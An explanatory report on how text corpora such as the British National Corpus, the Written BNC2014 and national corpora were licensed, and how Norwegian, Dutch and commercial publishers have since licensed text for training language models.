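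Neither court had to interpret a contract like the BNC's. A company that wanted to comply with such a contract could test whether the model completes passages from the samples, and block any answer that repeats more than a sentence. Blocking would control what users see, but it might not help if a court took the Munich view, because the copies would remain in the weights that the company was selling or distributing.

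The duty to erase all copies when the licence ends raises the same difficulty. A dictionary publisher can delete the corpus and go on selling its dictionary. An AI company could likewise keep its model if the model is only a result of its research. But if the weights contain copies of BNC texts, the company might have to erase the model or retrain it without them, since nobody can simply find a novel in the weights and delete it. On that reading, the model would be a poor investment, because the licence can be ended with a month's notice.

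It would also be hard to prove that a passage had come from the BNC. The consortium deliberately included bestsellers and prizewinning novels, and extracts from these books may appear many times in the web data used to train a model. A publisher that found a page of its novel in a chatbot's answer would have evidence of memorisation, but not necessarily of a breach of the BNC licence.

### The BNC in the BabyLM training sets

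Researchers have already trained many language models on part of the BNC. In 2023 a group of academics started the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Entrants in the main category could use 100 million words, about the size of the whole BNC, while developers of commercial models use trillions. The organisers supplied a training set that included film subtitles, children's stories and speech to small children. It also included about eight million words of dialogue from the BNC, or 8% of the total.

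The organisers' purpose fits the End User Licence well. They wanted to find out how models could learn from less text, and what this might reveal about how people learn language, which is linguistic research in the ordinary sense. But they put the training set online for anyone to download, which is harder to reconcile with the licence because clause 2c forbids users to give third parties access to any part of the corpus. Under the standard licence, they would have needed separate consent from the consortium to do this.

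By choosing dialogue, the organisers avoided the samples from novels and newspapers, whose owners are the most likely to object. The consortium also has a stronger claim to some of the dialogue than to any of the books, because the volunteers who carried tape recorders signed over all their rights. For the volunteers' own words, it could agree to almost anything compatible with its promise of anonymity. Its rights in what their friends and relatives said are less certain, because these people signed nothing, and under British law speakers can own the copyright in their words once somebody records them.

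The British National Corpus classes 8.8 million words as dialogue, of which 4.2 million are everyday conversation recorded by volunteers. The rest come from settings such as business meetings, classrooms, medical consultations and radio phone-ins, where the volunteers' form did not apply.

BabyLM also shows a practical weakness in the BNC's licensing. The End User Licence binds people who accept it, but someone who downloads the competition's training set may never see the licence. A commercial developer could collect the same file without knowing it contained BNC text. Copyright would still protect the words, but the register, the record of copies and the duty to erase them would no longer work. These safeguards were easier to maintain when Oxford posted CD-ROMs to people who had signed a form.

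### Who could give permission now

Oxford does not seem to have taken a public position on using the BNC to train AI models. The Literary and Linguistic Data Service provides its texts for "research and educational use" and requires users to follow each text's licence, but its terms do not mention AI training. The phrase "research and educational use" could discourage a commercial developer, but the BNC's own licence is more specific and is open to commercial researchers.

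A developer who wanted certainty about training would have to ask Oxford, which refers requests that do not fit the standard conditions to the consortium. The consortium may be willing to license the corpus on other terms. It could then define training, limit how much text a model may reproduce, and decide what happens to the model when the licence ends. Such a licence would settle the terms between the consortium and the developer, but it would not bind a publisher whose original permission did not cover that use. For a commercial chatbot, the consortium might therefore have to write to the rights holders again.

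Anyone seeking new permissions could start with the corpus's catalogue, which names the owner or publisher of each text. Many of those details are now more than thirty years old, and some authors will have died or recovered their rights from their publishers. Publishers also have a market for text that they did not have in 1991. Oxford University Press, which led the consortium, advertises a collection of 20 billion words for training large language models, about 200 times the size of the BNC, on Oxford Languages' *Language Data for AI* page. It advertises its academic books and journals on Oxford University Press' *Academic Data for AI* page. A publisher that now sells text to AI companies would have less reason to sign a second letter asking for it free of charge.

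## The same request repeated for the Written BNC2014

Two decades after the makers of the BNC wrote to publishers, a team at Lancaster University tried to get samples of newer books in much the same way for the Written BNC2014, the successor to the written part of the corpus. Abi Hawtin, the doctoral student who collected most of the texts, recorded in her thesis whom she asked and what they answered. The main accounts of the first BNC contain no such record.

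In *The British National Corpus Revisited*, Hawtin explained that the team would repeat the permission requests only for books, because negotiating with publishers would take so much time. For newspapers, magazines, websites and everything else, it would rely on exceptions in British copyright law. Books were to supply 41% of the written corpus, or 36.9 million words, a smaller share than in the original. To make room for tweets, blogs and other online writing, Hawtin cut mostly from books, because she expected them to be among the hardest texts to get.

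### The offer to publishers

Hawtin first emailed the permissions departments of ten large publishers, including Penguin Random House, HarperCollins and OUP. About three and a half months later, she wrote again to those that had not answered and added eight smaller publishers. She also approached Cambridge University Press, a partner in the wider BNC2014 project. These add up to 19, which matches her table, although she gives the total as 21 in her text.

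She asked each publisher for 5,000-word extracts from any fiction and non-fiction it had published in 2014, and for a signed letter of permission. She offered a credit in the corpus documentation but no fee. An attached document pointed out that 5,000 words is about a chapter, no more than publishers often put online as a free sample. Users would have to accept a licence that forbade commercial use and redistribution. Lancaster would keep a record of everyone who signed up, and publishers could ask for anonymised figures about these users.

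This request was in some ways smaller than the BNC consortium's. The samples were an eighth of the maximum length in the 1991 letter, and companies could not use the corpus to develop products. But smaller samples meant that the team needed more books. Filling the space for books would have taken about 7,400 extracts of 5,000 words, more than five times the number of book samples in the 2007 edition of the BNC.

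### What came back

Eight publishers replied and eleven did not. Five of the eleven were parts of Hachette, which replied only to tell Hawtin to contact its imprints separately. Anthem Press and Egmont promised to discuss the request but never wrote again. Several publishers could not handle a request for "any" books, so she drew up lists of around 200 titles from their catalogues. Palgrave Macmillan stopped replying after it received its list. OUP and HarperCollins worried that the user licence was a kind of Creative Commons licence. She explained that it was much stricter and sent them the full text, but they stopped replying too.

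Cambridge University Press, a partner in the project that seems to have wanted it to succeed, got further. Its lawyers found Hawtin's contract too simple and drafted a more detailed one, which Lancaster agreed to sign after a few changes. The press then found that it could not legally sign without permission from the author of each book. Asking them all would have taken a great deal of unpaid work, so it supplied nothing. Some years later, it did write to its authors about licensing their books for AI.

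Only Dunedin Academic Press sent any text. It quickly signed the simple contract and supplied samples from eight books. Six had British authors and were usable. At 5,000 words each, these six samples would have filled less than 0.1% of the space for books. Hawtin suggested that Dunedin was easier to deal with because a small publisher has no large legal department. This is plausible, but the quick signature may also mean that nobody checked the authors' contracts.

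### Personal contacts and authors

Senior members of the team then contacted people they knew at four publishers. Routledge and Bloomsbury did not answer. Elsevier seemed keen, but stopped replying when Hawtin sent a list of titles. John Benjamins, an academic publisher, quickly sent samples from 45 books, only seven of which had British authors.

She therefore had to discard 40 of the 53 samples that Dunedin and John Benjamins supplied. A company training a language model would have no reason to reject a book because its author was Canadian, so it would have got four times as much text for the same effort. But even all 53 samples contain only about 265,000 words, roughly as much as three novels.

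Getting texts from authors was no easier. Hawtin contacted two novelists, one of whom wanted to help but could not do so without her publisher's permission. The other helped to design an online form for submitting extracts and advertised it on Twitter. After several months, Hawtin had received one extract through the form. She thought the most likely reason was that authors' contracts did not allow them to contribute. It seems at least as likely that few authors saw the form, since one novelist's tweets were its main publicity.

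The first novelist could not agree without her publisher, whereas Cambridge University Press had found that it could not agree without its authors. Someone who asks only the author or only the publisher may therefore be refused by a person who would have liked to say yes.

Hawtin gave a more positive account in a 2021 article with Vaclav Brezina and Tony McEnery. They reported "substantial support" from Cambridge University Press, Dunedin, Elsevier and John Benjamins as the project developed. They had persuaded some publishers partly by arguing that the law already allowed the team to use the texts, so the publishers' help would only speed up the work. Elsevier had large teams mining its own publications, so helping took it very little effort. The article does not break down what each publisher gave, so it is hard to tell how many more books the team obtained with permission.

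### Copying books without asking

Hawtin found academic books in OAPEN, an online library of books published under open licences. The team downloaded 463 of the 4,588 titles and sampled them, eventually reaching its target of 5.4 million words of academic books. Checking each author's nationality would have taken too long, so she settled for books from British publishers.

Novels and popular non-fiction rarely have such licences. The team tried to collect the free samples on Amazon's website, but the site blocked copying. The team then scanned printed books from libraries and from the shelves of friends and colleagues. Software turned the scans into text, and people corrected the mistakes, which could take several hours per book. Fifty people signed up for a training day on which volunteers scanned books at the university, and the team later gave small prizes to a "contributor of the month".

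Hawtin relied on the fair-dealing exception for non-commercial research for the scans. Lancaster's copyright officer thought she would probably need permission for everything, and that copying more than a few lines might not be fair. But Christopher May, a Lancaster professor who specialises in intellectual property, thought she needed no permission as long as she stayed within fair dealing. She followed May because the copyright officer, like the lawyers at Cambridge University Press, had an institution to protect. That may well have made them too cautious, but May could still have been wrong, and his advice left open how much copying is fair.

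The team's answer to that question seems to have changed. Hawtin had defended the project's samples as fair partly because they would typically be only 5,000 words long, much shorter than the BNC's. For scanning, she allowed up to half of a book. The volunteers' instructions asked for 20,000 to 50,000 words, and ten scans that she used to compare software averaged about 22,500. The team may have shortened the scans before adding them to the corpus. Still, a publisher that had ignored a request for 5,000 words of a novel might have been surprised that volunteers had scanned several times as much.

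She had not planned to ask people before using their online posts either. When she surveyed people about this, most said they would rather be asked.

### A corpus that users can search but not download

Hawtin's draft licence would have let researchers keep full copies of the corpus for non-commercial work. But Lancaster University's *The British National Corpus 2014* states that the full written texts "cannot be released at this stage" for copyright reasons. People can search them for non-commercial research through Lancaster's software, #LancsBox X. The spoken part is available to download.

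Lancaster does not name the texts that cause the problem, but the scanned books are obvious candidates. The team copied them under an exception for research, and no rights holder had agreed to let it share copies. Hawtin also considered the separate exception for text and data mining but decided she could not use it for a corpus she meant to share.

A linguist can find out how often novelists use a word by searching a corpus, but training a language model requires the text itself. The BNC of the 1990s is therefore more useful for training than its successor. A university can download all of it because the consortium took the time to get permission to distribute the samples as well as to copy them.

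### The Thai and American national corpora

Teams in other countries had also taken the BNC as their model. Aroonmanakun, Tansiri and Nittayanuparp (2009), in *Thai National Corpus*, described a plan to collect 80 million words of written Thai in roughly the BNC's proportions. After about three years they had 14 million, and they blamed the delay mainly on permissions.

The Thai team first asked three major publishers to list their publications and mark those they held in electronic form. The publishers did not really understand what a corpus was, and only one sent a list. To make the task easier, the team then chose the titles itself, enclosed sample search results, and asked publishers only for the rights holders' addresses. Of the 22 publishers it contacted, seven sent the addresses, one refused and 14 did not answer.

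Aroonmanakun and colleagues then wrote to the authors, promising to remove a text whenever its author asked. They typed the texts themselves, so an author only had to sign a form and post it back. Of 780 authors, 250 (32%) agreed. Novelists were the least responsive, with 41 replies to 278 requests, possibly because the writers' association that supplied the addresses had an old list. If these novelists are among the 780, at least 209 of the other 502 authors (about 42%) agreed.

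The Thai team got much better results than Hawtin and seems to have offered no money either. The patronage of a Thai princess may have helped, but the team also asked authors to do very little work and let them change their minds. This suggests that writing to authors individually is worthwhile, at least for a corpus. It would be a slow way to collect millions of books, since about two-thirds of the authors did not agree even on these terms.

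A law firm had advised Aroonmanakun and colleagues not to rely on Thailand's copyright exceptions, partly because their samples could be as long as 40,000 words. Permission would also let them distribute the texts themselves, which gave them another reason to keep asking.

The American National Corpus was supposed to reach 100 million words, like the BNC, and publishers supported it from the beginning. *The American National Corpus*, an early description of the project, reports that a consortium of American, Japanese and European dictionary publishers, along with companies from other industries, provided the initial funding. In return, according to a presentation by the American National Corpus (2003), members could use each release immediately, while other companies had to wait until autumn 2007. The same presentation describes the project as "operating on a shoestring", with most of its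 money going on a full-time programmer.

Despite these incentives, very few of the publishers contributed texts, according to Hawtin's summary of the project. She put the released corpus at 22 million words, less than a quarter of the target. Only about 2% of it is fiction, and much of the rest comes from the online magazine *Slate*, the *New York Times* and biomedical articles.

The project did better when one organisation could give permission on behalf of many authors. Ide (2002), in *ACL proceedings paper in the American National Corpus*, announced that the Association for Computational Linguistics had allowed the corpus to use a selection of its conference papers. The papers were included by default, but authors could email her to have theirs removed.

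The American project used mostly texts it could lawfully pass on, so its corpus lacks the balance of the BNC. But anyone can download about 15 million words of it and use them for any purpose, and the Written BNC2014 has no equivalent. The permitted uses include training language models, which was one of the reasons for building the corpus.

### Collecting text from the web

Meanwhile, many corpus linguists had stopped asking for permission. In 2007 researchers built ukWaC, a corpus of two billion words, about 20 times the size of the BNC. They used a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves the text, and limited it to addresses ending in .uk. Hawtin estimated that a crawler could collect as much text in a few hours as her team would collect in years. Sketch Engine's *thTenTen* describes a Thai web corpus crawled in August and September 2018, part of a family of corpora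 in more than 30 languages with a target size of over ten billion words.

In *free tagged corpus*, a message to a mailing list for corpus linguists, Kilgarriff (2005) suggested making such collections available through online search. He argued that letting people search a corpus online does less than handing out copies. Google and Yahoo let people search the whole web, and "neither pay anything to data owners, nor even ask permission". The comparison is reasonable for corpus users, who see only short extracts, but less helpful to the corpus maker, who still has to copy every text in full. Two years later, Kilgarriff and colleagues called the copyright status of the web "a legal quagmire".

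The Corpus of Contemporary American English, which Mark Davies started after the American National Corpus had stalled, works in a similar way. It contains more than 560 million words, mostly from online text archives, and shows users only a few words around each search result. Davies argued that this was fair use because it did not compete with the originals.

Crawling has drawbacks for linguists. Nobody knows exactly when the pages in ukWaC were written, an address ending in .uk does not guarantee a British author, and the web contains few complete modern books that a crawler may freely copy. Because of this shortage, books would set Hawtin's corpus apart, so she kept trying to get them. Most AI developers care less about an author's nationality, so they had even less reason than linguists to keep writing letters.

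### Whether the method has stopped working

Hawtin concluded that compiling a corpus of books by asking publishers was "simply not possible any more, at least in the UK". Her results were bad, but they don't establish this, because the Written BNC2014 differed from the original BNC in almost everything except asking for free samples.

| | BNC, from 1991 | Written BNC2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | A consortium led by a publisher | A university team, mainly one doctoral student |
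| Money | Over £1 million for the whole corpus | A "slender budget" from a research centre |
| Trade bodies | Four supported the request | The email mentions none |
| Books requested | A named title | Any published in 2014 |
| Length of sample | Up to 40,000 words | About 5,000 words |
| Who provided the digital text | Mostly the consortium, by scanning or typing | The publisher |
| Commercial research | Allowed | Forbidden |

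Some of these differences support her. She asked for shorter samples and placed tighter limits on their use, so one might have expected more publishers to agree if their attitudes had not changed since 1991. The American project's own consortium members also gave very little, which suggests that having publishers in a consortium is not enough.

Other differences suggest that Hawtin could have done better with the same publishers. None of them refused outright. Most did not reply, and silence after one or two emails is weak evidence of what a publisher thinks. Project ACORN, which asked publishers for journal articles in the 1990s, had to send most of them several reminders. Permissions departments are also used to requests for particular books. Hawtin acknowledged in her email that publishers usually wanted a form, but she had not filled one in because she had no specific title in mind. This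 left the publisher to choose the books, check the rights in each one and prepare the files. The Thai team had made a similar mistake in its first letters, and got more help once it named the titles.

Cambridge University Press needed its authors' consent, so more staff and better letters would not have solved the problem there. Publishers in 1991 must often have needed the same consent, though some may have signed without checking. If so, publishers may only have become more careful since then about giving away rights that belong to their authors, rather than less generous. That care is good for authors but makes permission slower and more expensive to get.

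Germany's national reference corpus, DeReKo, shows that permission can work on a large scale. It began in 1964 and had grown to 42 billion words by 2018, and Hawtin reports that it included only licensed material. Its makers have not published a breakdown, so it is unclear how much of this comes from books. They accepted strict conditions: users must log in, can reach the texts only through special software, and must not be able to reconstruct a full text from the results. The licences allow academic use and forbid any direct or indirect commercial use, so a company could not sell a model trained on the corpus.

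## National language models trained with rights holders' agreement in Norway and the Netherlands

While Germany's DeReKo rules out commercial use, Norway and the Netherlands have obtained newspaper text for language models that businesses and public bodies will be able to use. Like the BNC's makers, the organisers had public money and negotiated with rights holders over text in a national language, but in these projects the rights holders get paid. Norway pays a fixed sum every year, and Dutch publishers are to share whatever the Dutch model earns.

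### Norway's Mímir experiment

In December 2023 the Norwegian Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the National Library to study the use of copyrighted material in training Norwegian models, according to NTNU's *The project “MIMIR” on copyrighted content*. The library already had the text from years of digitising its collection. Rights holders wanted compensation if it used their work for training, and the ministry needed evidence before it could design a payment scheme.

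The library formed a consortium with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) for a project called Mímir. According to the National Library of Norway's *The Mimir Project Technical Report* (2025), the consortium had six months, from January to July 2024, to prepare the data, train the models, create the tests and write up the results.

The researchers trained some models on text that included copyrighted Norwegian newspapers and books, and others on text without them. The models trained with the copyrighted material did better, according to the Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material*. When the researchers looked at different kinds of text separately, newspapers and books tended to improve the scores, but fiction seemed to lower them.

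This kind of comparison is more informative than comparing different companies' chatbots, because the researchers decided what went into each model. It does not show why the copyrighted text helped. Newspapers and books may have helped because they are well edited, or because they gave the model more Norwegian to learn from, since there is not much Norwegian online. Either way, the rights holders had text that the library could not easily get elsewhere.

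The result for fiction is unfavourable to novelists, but it depends on what the researchers tested. A test of factual knowledge doesn't measure how well a model writes dialogue. If the ministry had based payments on these scores, novelists might have received nothing, even if people later used the models to write stories.

The Mímir researchers measured what a whole category of text contributed to a language model, whereas the BNC's makers never measured the value of their texts. The Mímir results are useful to a body that negotiates for all newspapers, but much less useful for deciding what to pay one journalist. They don't include a price for the text, so the two sides still had to negotiate one.

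### Bokhylla, Norway's online bookshelf

Norway already had a way of licensing books in bulk. Kopinor sells licences on behalf of associations of authors, publishers and other rights holders. In 2012 it made an agreement with the National Library for Bokhylla ("the bookshelf"), an online library of books published in Norway up to 2000. The library pays Kopinor a fee for each page. People with Norwegian internet addresses can read the books in full but generally cannot download or print them, according to Kopinor.

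Bokhylla's extended collective licence also covers authors who never joined any of Kopinor's associations, though they can have their books taken down.

Most of these books now sell few copies, so authors probably lose little when people read them on a screen. Training a model is a different use, with different risks, and an agreement that lets people read books does not obviously permit it. The library therefore went back to Kopinor for a new agreement.

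### A fixed annual payment for Norwegian newspapers

The two sides signed the agreement on 19 December 2025. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) names 23 associations as parties, including those of novelists, non-fiction writers, translators and book publishers. But it covers only newspaper text, and excludes books, magazines, the specialist press and all pictures. According to Kopinor, the articles must also be more than a year old, so the models cannot learn current news from them.

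The library pays NOK 45 million for 2026, or about £3.3 million, and the sum rises with inflation. Neither side can normally end the agreement before January 2028, so the rights holders can expect at least NOK 90 million. Kopinor receives the money and has to divide it. The library is to help by giving Kopinor information about the dataset.

The payment does not depend on how many people use the models. The library may release them to the public under a royalty-free licence, and Norwegian universities that train models for research may do the same. But the library may not pass on the newspaper texts. A company that wants to train its own model on them must get the rights holders' permission, and the library will then help deliver the files. Only the library and its research partners need to handle the texts in Norway, whereas the BNC's makers distributed theirs and had to rely on each user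 to look after them.

Newspapers could lose readers to a free model that reported the news, so the agreement does not let the library train or distribute specialised models for news services. It also exempts publishers from one restriction in the user licence as long as they have not withdrawn their texts, which gives them a small reason not to withdraw them.

A rights holder can withdraw its works at any time, but only from future training. It can also list individual articles for removal, for example because they are defamatory, and the library must act on an updated list every three months. Models the library has already trained and shared may stay in use, even if the whole agreement ends. This avoids a serious problem with the BNC's End User Licence, under which a company might have to erase its model when the licence ended. It also means that a publisher cannot fully reverse a decision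 to take part.

If too many publishers withdraw, the library can renegotiate or leave the agreement. It accepted the terms on the assumption that the remaining texts would be representative in volume, language, genre and period. A library that depends on a small country's newspapers would have far fewer replacements to choose from than the BNC's designers had when they needed to replace a book.

If a newspaper that Kopinor represents never replies, it is taken to have agreed. If a newspaper that Kopinor does not represent never replies, the library may use its text only if the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as a representative organisation for this purpose. The agreement would then work as an extended collective licence, like the one for Bokhylla. If the law on extended licences turns out not to cover training, Kopinor and the library will split the cost of claims from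 rights holders Kopinor does not represent. Kopinor must meet most other claims over uses that the library has paid for, whereas the BNC consortium offers its users no such protection.

The agreement covers what the library does with the newspapers, but it leaves a large gap because it doesn't cover any earlier training of the model the library starts from. The library could take a model that another developer had trained on text copied without permission, and train it further on newspapers it had paid for. This would cost much less than training a model from scratch and would probably produce a better one, but much of the model's ability would come from work used without asking its authors.

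### GPT-NL and the Dutch newspapers

The developers of GPT-NL, a Dutch and English language model, avoided this problem by training from scratch. Three organisations run the project: TNO, which does applied research; SURF, an IT cooperative for Dutch universities; and the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI). They began in 2023 with a budget of €13.5 million. De Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *System Architecture Document*, explain that the model follows the design of Google's Gemma 3 but that its 26 billion weights started with random values.

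Paul Keller of the European think tank Open Future describes GPT-NL's rules for training data in the think tank's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026). The developers used a text only if it was out of copyright, came from the public sector, had an open licence, or was covered by a contract with its owner. They even left out Dutch Wikipedia, fearing that its licence might oblige them to release the model openly. Keller thinks this fear is almost certainly mistaken.

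According to the Dutch IT magazine Computable, an organisation that wants to contribute data first settles the licence terms, which can let it keep ownership. It then signs a contract and uploads its files through a secure link, and the developers remove personal details. Contributors can also join a "content board", which gives them a say in the project. The Dutch national library, KB, is a member of the board and supplied only texts free of copyright.

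The largest agreement came in July 2025, a month after training began. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) announced that members of NDP Nieuwsmedia, the trade association of commercial news publishers, would supply archives from more than 30 newspapers and other news titles. The news agency ANP joined them. Together they provided over 20 billion tokens, about 150 times as many as the BNC contains.

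Even this is a small part of what a model needs. For the later stages of training, de Oliveira Filho and colleagues had about 549 billion tokens, of which only 61 billion were Dutch. Most of the rest were English and computer code. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, describe 36 billion Dutch tokens available under permissive licences. Most of the other 25 billion presumably come from text that the project licensed from publishers. If so, the licensed text makes up about 40% of the Dutch material but only about 5% of the total.

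The newspapers matter more than one would expect from this 5%, because much of the free Dutch text is poor. The developers rated the newspapers as high quality but the National Archives' historical records as low quality, since the software that read the scans made errors in about 8% of the text. Their stock of high-quality Dutch grew from 15 billion to 46 billion tokens after the first stage of training, apparently mainly because of the news archives.

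The developers also repeated the Dutch texts to make the model better at Dutch. Figures from de Oliveira Filho and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on each newspaper article about five times on average. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, and publishers worried that people could extract their articles from the model. The developers built in technical measures to prevent this, although TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) does not explain how they work.

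### A share of the revenue

The publishers receive nothing in advance, but Open Future reports that contributors will together receive half of the net revenue from GPT-NL licences. This suited a project with little money. The publishers could earn more than from a fixed fee if the model succeeds, but they carry most of the risk. Norway's NOK 45 million is about €3.8 million, so GPT-NL would need net licence revenue of about €7.6 million a year to pay its contributors as much. That is more than half of the project's starting budget.

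GPT-NL's first customers don't show whether it can earn that much, because they are the government and the project's own partners, who have reasons to support it even if another model is better or cheaper. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* describes five pilots. The Dutch interior ministry is paying for three, and TNO and the NFI are running the other two themselves. One pilot tests whether GPT-NL can improve a chatbot that answers residents' questions for nearly 30 municipalities, and another tests whether it can help civil servants write clearer letters.

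It is also unclear how much of the money will reach the people who wrote the articles. The Auteursbond, a Dutch authors' union, has pointed out that the terms do not settle whether or how journalists will be paid.

The developers first planned to let contributors leave at any time. They dropped this plan because they could not retrain the model for each request or make sure that every customer switched to the latest version. TNO describes two alternatives for a contributor that leaves. Either the developers take steps to keep its content out of the model's answers, or it continues to receive payments until they release a new version. The team did not want contributors to feel that they could never leave, but under both options their content remains in the existing model. The BNC's permission form did not offer contributors payment or a way to withdraw.

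### How well GPT-NL performs

GPT-NL was still in closed testing in June 2026, with a wider release planned for the second half of the year. Organisations would need a paid licence, and the weights would be available on request. The best public evidence of its ability therefore comes from tests that the developers ran in 2025, before they trained the model to follow instructions.

GPT-NL's results are mostly weak. It scored 90% at judging whether Dutch book reviews were positive or negative, but 51% on Dutch reading comprehension. On factual knowledge in Dutch, it scored 2 on a scale where random guessing gives about 0. An earlier version was also worse than Meta's Llama 3.1 at finding information in long texts. It averaged 80% with texts of about 4,000 tokens and 70% with texts of about 16,000, compared with 95% and 92% for Llama 3.1.

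Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the NFI's part of the project until September 2025, compared GPT-NL's Dutch scores with those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and a newer model from the French company Mistral, none of which was designed specifically for Dutch. At least two of the three beat GPT-NL on each of the four measures he used. GPT-3.5 powered the first version of ChatGPT in 2022, so this is a low standard for a model finished three years later. Saskia Lensink, GPT-NL's product manager, has said it summarises better than some older models, including what she called ChatGPT-3, but in Rijgersberg's comparison, GPT-NL's summaries scored at about the lowest level the test can usefully measure. She may have been thinking of the original GPT-3, or of results from a later version of GPT-NL.

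The low knowledge score may exaggerate the problem, because the test is multiple choice and de Oliveira Filho and colleagues found that the model had trouble with tasks that required only a letter as the answer. Further training could help with that, though Rijgersberg does not expect it to change the scores dramatically.

Keller blames the decision to use only text with permission. He compares GPT-NL with Apertus, a Swiss public model whose developers used web text unless its owners had opted out. The smaller version of Apertus has 8 billion weights, less than a third as many as GPT-NL, yet it did better on all four measures, scoring 41 on factual knowledge. This is good evidence that a public project can respect opt-outs and still build a better model than GPT-NL, but weaker evidence that asking for permission caused the difference. Apertus had more training text of a different kind, and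 the models differ in other ways, as Keller acknowledges. Measuring the policy's effect would take an experiment like Mímir's, with two versions of GPT-NL that differed only in whether they were trained on web text.

Even so, his explanation is plausible. GPT-NL did worst on general knowledge and everyday reasoning. The publishers were generous with their archives, but the web covers far more subjects than newspapers and council minutes do.

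Keller would replace permission with a levy on the revenue from commercial AI models. Developers could use any publicly available text, and part of the money would go to authors, publishers, libraries and others who produce or look after information. He points out that GPT-NL already works rather like this, since contributors share a pool of revenue, except that a contract binds only the developers who sign it. A levy would also reach the large companies that would never sign. But no author could refuse. Novelists who mainly want payment might gain, but those who object to having their books used at all would lose the choice, which was the one thing the BNC's letter gave them.

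### The terms compared with the BNC's

| | BNC | Norwegian newspaper agreement | GPT-NL newspaper agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | None | NOK 45 million a year | Half of net licence revenue, shared among contributors |
| Amount of text | Up to 40,000 words of a title | Newspaper text over a year old | Archives of more than 30 titles |
| Purpose | Language research and language products | Norwegian and Sámi language models | A Dutch and English language model |
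| Who may use the result | Anyone who accepts the corpus licence | Anyone who accepts the model licence | Customers and researchers with a licence |
| If a rights holder never replies | The text stays out | Included if Kopinor represents it, or if the state approves an extended licence | The text stays out |

The BNC's makers protected publishers by taking only part of each book. The Norwegian and Dutch projects took much more text, but protected publishers by not giving users the articles. The Norwegian project also excluded recent news. Excluding recent news suits newspapers because few people will pay for last year's paper, but waiting a year would do little to protect a novelist, whose book can sell for decades.

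Neither country has yet made a comparable agreement for a large collection of modern books, even though Norway's authors and book publishers belong to associations that signed the newspaper deal. This may be partly because a newspaper company often controls the rights in most of its articles and keeps them in a digital archive, so one agreement can cover decades of articles. A book publisher may need each author's consent, as Cambridge University Press did for the Written BNC2014. Kopinor could remove that need through an extended licence, as it did for Bokhylla, if its authors' associations accepted the terms.

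The newspaper agreements were quicker to make than thousands of separate requests, partly because nobody had to ask each journalist. In Norway, the journalists' union was among the associations Kopinor represented, so reporters had at least an indirect voice. The Dutch agreement was with reporters' employers, so a newspaper there may have agreed to language model training that some of its reporters dislike.

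## Paid licences between publishers and AI companies

Commercial publishers have been selling AI companies access to their books since about 2023, whereas neither Norway nor the Netherlands has licensed a large collection of modern books for training. The publishers' deals are private, so most of what outsiders know comes from company accounts, leaks and letters publishers sent to their authors. Some publishers asked each author before including a book, while others decided that their existing contracts with authors allowed the sale.

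### HarperCollins and Microsoft

In November 2024, HarperCollins became the first of the "Big Five" (the largest US publishers of books for general readers) to license books for AI training, according to Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024). HarperCollins confirmed only that an AI company would make "limited use of select nonfiction backlist titles", meaning older books. Bloomberg, citing an anonymous source, identified the company as Microsoft. Bloomberg's reporter, Alice Robb, had received an offer under the deal for her own book, *Why We Dream*, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books*.

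The main terms come from Publishers Weekly and from the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*, a statement by an American writers' organisation:

- The AI company pays $5,000 for each title, which HarperCollins and the author share equally. The author's $2,500 does not count towards paying off an advance.
- The licence lasts three years.
- A book goes in only if its author signs an addendum to the publishing contract.
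- The company's AI system may output no more than 200 consecutive words "and/or" 5% of a book's text.
- The company will not take text from pirate sites.

The BNC's makers protected authors by storing only part of most books, whereas HarperCollins gives the buyer the whole book and limits how much of it the model may repeat. The Guild gives the limits as 200-word passages "and/or" 5% of the book, so it is unclear whether both always apply. In an 80,000-word book, 5% is 4,000 words, or twenty such passages. Either way, an author has to trust the company to enforce the limits, because she cannot test every answer the system gives.

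The Guild says that authors normally keep the AI training rights to their general books, and that HarperCollins therefore had no right to sell them without asking. HarperCollins wrote to thousands of authors but does not seem to have disclosed how many accepted.

Some authors reacted badly. Daniel Kibblesmith posted the offer for his picture book *Santa's Husband* online with the comment "Abominable." The book is fiction, so HarperCollins may have approached a wider group of authors than its announcement about non-fiction suggests.

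Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, told Publishers Weekly that most of his authors were uneasy, partly because they did not know who the buyer was. The BNC's rights holders, by contrast, could inspect a register of everyone who held the corpus. Gottlieb also asked what would happen after three years, since nobody can untrain a model.

The price is harder to judge. For an old book that sells a few dozen copies a year, $2,500 is probably more than the author would otherwise earn from it, but for a bestseller it is very little. The fee is flat, so a picture book earns as much as a long biography. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, said that an author with ten titles would receive "meaningful money", which at this rate is $25,000. But the Guild thinks the publisher's half is far too much, and would give the publisher only the equivalent of an agent's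 commission, plus something for work such as preparing the files. The Association of American Literary Agents reminded its members that an early royalty rate for e-books had quickly become the industry standard. According to Rasenberger, HarperCollins has agreed that the deal is a one-off and sets no precedent, but the next publisher to negotiate will know what these authors accepted.

### Academic publishers that relied on existing contracts

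Taylor & Francis and Wiley had already sold access to academic books and journals. Taylor & Francis gave Microsoft non-exclusive access for $10 million, plus further payments over three years, according to the Authors Guild. The Bookseller reported in *Wiley, Cambridge University Press and Oxford University Press confirm AI partnerships* that Taylor & Francis expected to earn $75 million from AI companies, including a second, unnamed buyer. Wiley earned $23 million from its first deal. To the Guild's knowledge, neither publisher had contacted its authors.

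Academics complained in July 2024 that nobody had told them about the Microsoft deal and that they were getting no extra money. Taylor & Francis replied that it limited verbatim copying and respected authors' contractual rights to royalties. Wiley also promised that authors and learned societies would benefit "in accordance with existing contractual agreements". Neither statement helps authors whose contracts provide no royalty, as is usual for journal articles.

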